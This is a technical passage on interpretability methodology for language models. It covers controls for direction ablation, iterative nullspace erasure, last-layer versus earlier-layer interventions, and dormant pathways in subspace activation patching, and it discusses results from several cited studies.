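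4. Compare arms on the same texts. For a margin or log-probability, subtract the control's effect from the real direction's effect on each text, then average the differences. For a yes-or-no outcome, count the changes in each direction. In Jalal-Kamali's first half, removing the fitted direction stopped the clarifying question on 14 requests and introduced it on 2, which gives p = 0.004 in McNemar's test for paired outcomes.

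5. Compute intervals by resampling whole prompts, not individual tokens, because tokens from the same prompt aren't independent. Related prompts may need resampling as a group. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), resampling complete groups made the intervals 1.09 to 1.30 times as wide, although it didn't change any of the 63 conclusions about whether an interval excluded zero.

6. Treat the control directions as a separate sample. If $n$ of $N$ controls have an effect at least as large as the real one, the one-sided p-value is $(n+1)/(N+1)$. With 20 controls it can't fall below 0.048. With the 500 that Jiang used, the minimum is 0.002. Testing several directions or measurements calls for a correction and therefore for more controls.

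7. Report the size of every edit next to its effect. The useful numbers are the component's mean and standard deviation, its cosine with the state, the distance moved as a share of the state's length, and the ratio of lengths before and after. Eftekharizadeh checked edit sizes in this way and found that the one result to pass his criterion compared edits of unequal size, which limits what it shows about the direction.

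## How far a last-layer test supports a claim of use

Even a well-controlled ablation can support less than the sentence "the model uses this direction" suggests, because the sentence can mean three different things:

- **Response:** the output head's logits change when the state's component along the direction changes.
- **Necessity:** the model needs the information that the component carries, and couldn't make the same prediction from the rest of the state.
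- **Upstream use:** earlier layers used the property while they computed the final state.

Upstream use, response by the head, and necessity can each occur without the others. Suppose a user asks a model whether a statement is true. The model's middle layers might work out the answer along a truth direction and then raise the logit of "True" by writing to a different direction. The truth direction would remain in the final state, but the head wouldn't respond to it, even though earlier layers had used it. Or the final state might hold the truth value along two directions that both affect the head. Removing either would change the logits, but the other could keep the right answer's logit highest, so neither would be necessary for that answer.

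A last-layer ablation directly tests only whether the model's output changes when the direction is removed. The earlier layers have already run by then, so the result can't show what they did with the property. Removing one direction also doesn't show that all information about the property is gone.

### Refitting the probe after the ablation

Jiang measured how much information survives. Most experiments used small four-layer models with 128-dimensional states: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, a design that updates a running state instead of using attention. The models learned three tasks, each with an exact answer at every position. In Parity, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S₃, it is the combined effect of a sequence of reorderings of three objects, which has six possible values. In Dyck-2, it is the number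 of brackets still open, up to 10, in a string with two bracket types. Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on all three tasks, and Pythia-410M only on Dyck-2, with four random seeds for each.

Jiang trained a linear probe for the answer, ablated its direction, and trained a new probe on the ablated states. On Dyck-2, probe accuracy at the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after ablation. On Parity, accuracy at Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 combinations of small model, task and seed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed every direction in the original probe's weights, of which there were ten on Dyck-2.

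In the earlier toy state $h = (y, y)$, deleting one coordinate makes a model fail if it depends on that coordinate, even though $y$ is still readable from the other one. A model that depends on the other coordinate keeps its accuracy, even though it can't do the task without $y$. Neither a large drop in accuracy after ablation nor a zero drop can therefore prove whether the information was necessary.

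Both patterns appeared in the real models. On Dyck-2, the ablation reduced task accuracy by almost a third, but the refitted probe's accuracy did not fall. On Parity and S₃, the ablation reduced task accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%.

A null result can also come from a poor direction. Researchers often standardise each coordinate before training a probe, then divide the probe's weights by the coordinates' standard deviations to return to the original space. This gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, and ablating it reduced performance by 0.02%. Jiang discards single-direction results when the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

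These experiments used trained probes, and a difference of means behaves differently. In the toy state it gives $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and removing that leaves $(0, 0)$ for both values of $y$. The general reason is short. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class means and $u = \Delta\mu/\|\Delta\mu\|$, the difference after ablation is

$$\Delta\mu - (\Delta\mu \cdot u)\,u = 0.$$

Removing the direction between the two class means gives every linear score the same average in both classes, at least on the texts used to compute the means. The mean difference may be slightly different on new texts, and a nonlinear probe may still separate the classes. Even so, for a yes-or-no property, a probe refitted after this ablation is likely to recover less information than one refitted after removing a probe's weight vector.

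### Erasing a whole subspace

To make the information unreadable, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly probes for the information and deletes the directions the probe finds. Elazar and colleagues had applied the same method to BERT. Jiang removed at most 100 directions from the small models and 256 from the pretrained ones. The loss in the table is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the deletion destroyed. Chance accuracy for a probe is 0.50 on Parity and 0.09 on Dyck-2.

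| Task and model | Layers, counted from 0 | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Loss, probe subspace | Loss, random subspace of equal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 3 of 0–3 | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, LSTM | 3 of 0–3 | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 3 of 0–3 | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 0 of 0–3 | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
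| Parity, Pythia-160M | 9–11 of 0–11 | 140 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 22–23 of 0–23 | 255 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 6–10 of 0–11 | 256 | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |

On Parity, the two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces. Nine of the ten model-task combinations for the small models on Parity and S₃ lost between 0.78 and 0.98. Single-direction ablation had made the same representations look almost irrelevant. The contrast may be smaller, because an appendix lists single-direction drops on Parity of 32% for the small transformer and 19% for the small Mamba.

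Erasure itself does damage, most clearly on Dyck-2. Removing 100 of 128 dimensions leaves little of the state, and removing a random subspace of that size caused a loss of 0.586 for the transformer. The comparison is much cleaner at 32 directions, with a loss of 0.829 for the probe subspace and 0.038 for a random one. Even then, the random subspace matches the probe subspace in dimension but not necessarily in variance. Jiang did match variance for single directions, and removing those controls caused a loss of at most 0.004.

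The erasure is also often incomplete. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit, and the losses varied widely between seeds, by ±0.35 for Pythia on Parity. Jiang treats the pretrained losses as lower bounds on the loss from a complete erasure. Even a complete erasure would remove only the information that a linear probe can read.

At the last layer, a complete erasure is bound to ruin the predictions if the property is the answer itself, as in these tasks, and only a norm and a linear head follow. Apart from the effects of a bias or offset, the head is also a linear classifier, so it can't succeed where every linear probe fails. The failed predictions confirm that the erasure worked, but we already knew that the model needed linearly readable information about its own answer. Erasure at the last layer is more informative when the property differs from the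 answer, such as a word's part of speech in a model that predicts the word.

Erasure was incomplete in the LSTM row, since a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. The model nevertheless lost almost all of its ability to output parity, because the original head depended on the deleted directions and couldn't use the information that remained. This is strong evidence that the model's output responds to removing those directions.

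In one Mamba seed on Parity, deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514 but did not reduce the model's performance. That shouldn't normally happen if a linear head follows this last layer. The remaining information might lie in the state's length, which can affect the ranking when the head has a bias, or the probe may have missed a linear signal. A single seed is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

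### Three studies where readability and use differ

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on properly nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. A probe on the last block's states accounted for 71% to 89% of the variation in nesting depth across four versions of the task. In all four, removing the depth direction left accuracy unchanged on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket.

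Sharma and colleagues also fitted a probe for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing two of its directions had no effect either, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. With eight directions removed, the loss was 1.5 points for the probe's directions and 48.5 points for random ones. Removing random directions can therefore lower accuracy more than removing the probe's directions, if the probe's directions lie in a part of the state that matters little for the measured task.

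The models chose the right bracket mostly through attention. In the second layer, each closing bracket attended almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection.

This is strong evidence that the choice between bracket types doesn't depend on the depth direction in the final state, but weaker evidence that depth has no effect on the output. A training string can end only at depth zero, and at the maximum depth the next token must be a closing bracket. Accuracy on distant closing brackets wouldn't detect a change in either prediction, but a KL divergence or the end token's margin could. Singh's counter languages are a different task, in which the depth of each bracket type determines which tokens are valid, so the head's reliance on depth there doesn't contradict this result.

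In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. When they removed eight dimensions, the share of attention on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78. So directions with little influence on the final prediction can still contribute to an earlier computation. The size of that contribution is uncertain, because they report no random control for this edit, and removing eight random directions elsewhere in the same model did a lot of damage.

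Removing the truth direction from Tiwari and colleagues had a clear but moderate effect on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 under a prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly. Removing the whole direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for removing 16 random features. Most answers stayed the same, perhaps because their margins were too large for this change to reverse or because the model carried the same information elsewhere.

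When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model, 86 of 710 "True" answers became "False", but only 4 of 90 "False" answers became "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing features that always push towards "True" would produce this imbalance even if their strength didn't depend on whether the statement was true. Replacing each feature with its mean instead of zero would show how much of the effect came from a constant push towards "True".

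In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a wider gap between what a probe could read and what a model answered. They used questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, probes were at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the evidence supported, but the models' "Yes" or "No" answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

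The ablation used pairs of prompts that swapped cause and effect, and removed the main direction of difference between their hidden states. Its effect was measured as the reduction in KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing this direction at layer 27 of 28 reduced the divergence by 96.3% on 30 commonsense pairs. Removing a direction fitted in the same way on nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had practically no effect.

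Ding and Zhang also pushed the component the other way, setting it to values up to two standard deviations above its commonsense average. Accuracy on 80 questions changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, but with so few questions, they consider changes below about ten points unresolved.

The erasure was also a larger edit than the pushes. On commonsense questions, the component averaged 26.3 with a standard deviation of 3.8, so setting it to zero moved a typical state by about seven standard deviations. On the questions in the pushing experiment, it averaged 24.1, so even the strongest push moved it by only about 10. The erasure therefore removed a large constant along with the difference between the prompts. If losing that constant made the same token nearly certain for both prompts, their predictions would converge even if the head hardly depended on the difference. Erasing a random direction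 can't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to have such a large average component, but setting the original component to its mean instead of zero would.

Replacing the whole layer-27 state with the one from a matched commonsense question worked better, correcting 57% of 42 answers that the model had gotten wrong. But so close to the end of the network, replacing the whole state mostly makes the model give its prediction for the matched question. After the last block, it does so exactly, which is why Jiang treats such a replacement only as a check of the code. The 57% is therefore weak evidence about what any one direction does.

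### What an earlier ablation adds and confuses

An ablation in the middle of the network can reveal uses that a last-layer test can't, because later blocks may depend on the direction. Jiang fitted and ablated a separate probe direction at every layer. For Mamba-130M on Dyck-2, the resulting loss was 46% at layer 19 but only 0.7% at layer 23, the last layer, even though the probe there was 99% accurate. For Pythia-160M, the loss was 30% at layer 7 and 19% at layer 11, its last layer. The peaks varied by about 20 percentage points between seeds, so their exact heights are unreliable. But a researcher who tested only Mamba's last layer could easily conclude that the model doesn't use depth.

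Removing the direction at an earlier layer tests more of the ways the model might use it, but the result is harder to interpret. Later blocks can compensate for a missing component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do when researchers remove the heads that normally supply a name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) showing that such dormant backups can produce false negatives. A small effect may therefore mean that the model doesn't use the direction, or that it does and later blocks compensated for the removal. A large effect is also ambiguous, because later blocks can amplify any unusual change to the state.

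The residual stream offers a way to separate these effects. Suppose a researcher removes $u$ after layer $\ell$. Every later block $m$ then adds an update $\Delta'_m$ instead of its original update $\Delta_m$, and the final state changes by

$$-(h_\ell \cdot u)\,u \;+\; \sum_{m > \ell} (\Delta'_m - \Delta_m).$$

The first term is the removed component, carried unchanged to the final layer. The sum is the later blocks' response to its removal. Passing the first term alone through the head, with the final norm frozen, gives the direct effect on the margin. If the direct effect lowers the margin by 2 but the full ablation lowers it by only 0.3, the later blocks and the norm together restored 1.7. If the direct effect lowers it by 0.1 and the full ablation by 2, most of the effect came through later computation. Comparing the results with the norm live and frozen then separates the norm's share.

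For the truth direction in Gemma, this calculation would show how much of the 18.1% came directly from the component and how much came from what the blocks after layer 20 computed in its absence.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues raise a different objection, about what an intervention creates. They study subspace activation patching, in which an experimenter takes the hidden state's component along a direction for one prompt and writes it into the state for another. If the output changes as expected, experimenters usually conclude that the direction carries the property.

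Their counterexample combines two perpendicular directions. The component along the first differs between the prompts but has no path to the output. The component along the second could change the output but is the same for both prompts, so this direction is normally dormant. Let $v$ be the unit vector halfway between the two directions. Patching along $v$ changes the component along the dormant direction by half the difference between the prompts along the disconnected one. This changes the output even though neither direction carried the property to the output in the intact model.

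They found such patterns in tasks that involved choosing a name or recalling a fact. The patterns were in the inner activations of feed-forward networks, where the output weights map many directions to zero and so leave them disconnected. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they describe one residual-stream direction that passed further checks.

According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Wu and colleagues dispute the claim that the pathway was dormant. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe an equivalent reading in which both subspaces carry the property and their effects cancel, but they think it implausible that so many parts of a model would contain such a pair.

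When only the head follows the edit, no dormant computation in a later block can be activated. But the geometric part of the objection still applies, and it applies to ablation as well as patching. Take a post-norm state with two coordinates, where the True–False margin equals the second coordinate. Only the first coordinate varies with truth. The direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ separates the two statements perfectly, with components of 3.54 and −2.12:

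| Statement | Intact state | Intact margin | State after removing $u$ | Margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 1) | 1 | (1.5, −1.5) | −1.5 |
| False | (−4, 1) | 1 | (−2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |

The intact model answers "True" by the same margin for both statements, so its margin doesn't depend on truth. Removing $u$ reverses the answer for one statement and increases the margin for "True" for the other, so the ablation creates a dependence on truth. The head responds to movement along $u$, but the intact model didn't use $u$ to choose between the answers according to truth.

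The number of disconnected directions depends on the measurement. For the whole output, a disconnected direction has to lie near the head's null space or move all logits equally, and GPT-2 Small has only a dozen or so near-null directions. For a single margin between two tokens' logits, every direction perpendicular to the difference between the tokens' rows in the head is disconnected, which in a 4,096-dimensional state leaves 4,095 dimensions.

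Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check based on whole-state patching, which copies the entire state from one prompt to another and requires no training. Patching after the last block has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole state, the remaining parts must together have an effect in the opposite direction.

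Patching a direction trained for its effect on the output often changed the output more than replacing the whole hidden state did. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one such direction after the last block moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole state, the two effects were close across 14 models. The excess came largely from the training objective, so it isn't evidence that the network relies more strongly on the direction.

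The same accounting works for a post-norm ablation. Let $g$ be the difference between two tokens' rows in the output head, and $\Delta\mu$ the difference between the class means. The average margin differs between the classes by

$$\Delta\mu \cdot g = (\Delta\mu \cdot u)(u \cdot g) + \text{the contribution of everything perpendicular to } u.$$

In the example, $\Delta\mu = (8, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$. The total difference in margin is 0, the sum of 4 along $u$ and −4 from the rest. Removing $u$ leaves the −4, the difference between −1.5 and 2.5 in the table. A researcher who reports only the 4 would miss that the intact margins were equal.

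When $u$ is a difference of means, the term along $u$ equals the whole difference for every pair of tokens, so the remaining parts can't cancel it on average. In the example, that direction is $(1, 0)$, and removing it correctly leaves both margins at 1. Checking for cancellation matters most for a direction trained to change the output. It also matters for a linear probe's weight vector, which can point in a different direction from the difference of means.

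### The case for the narrower claim

A last-layer test shows less than an ablation at an earlier layer, but its result has fewer alternative explanations. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the final state a complete cut, meaning that the next-token prediction depends on the prompt only through that state. No later block can compensate for the removal, and the researcher can check the code's output against the exact formula for the logits.

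A last-layer test is trivial if it reports only whether the logits change, because removing almost any direction changes some logits, and the algebra alone can establish this. The algebra doesn't show how large the removed component is on real texts, whether it varies with the property, or whether the logit changes are large enough to matter against the original margins. These depend on the model's hidden states, so they have to be measured on data.

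The narrower claim can also be wrong, and a researcher can check for three kinds of error. Mean replacement and length-matched controls check for two. The third check compares the component's contribution with that of the perpendicular remainder. If the two cancel, the intact prediction doesn't depend on the property in the way the ablation suggests. All three checks use the saved states and the fixed head, and require no assumptions about later layers.

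Claims about necessity and upstream use need different experiments. If a probe refitted after the ablation can still recover the information, a drop in performance doesn't prove that the prediction needed it. Erasing a subspace tests necessity more directly but may also remove much other information. To test upstream use, the researcher has to intervene before the layers in question run, but later computation then makes the result ambiguous.
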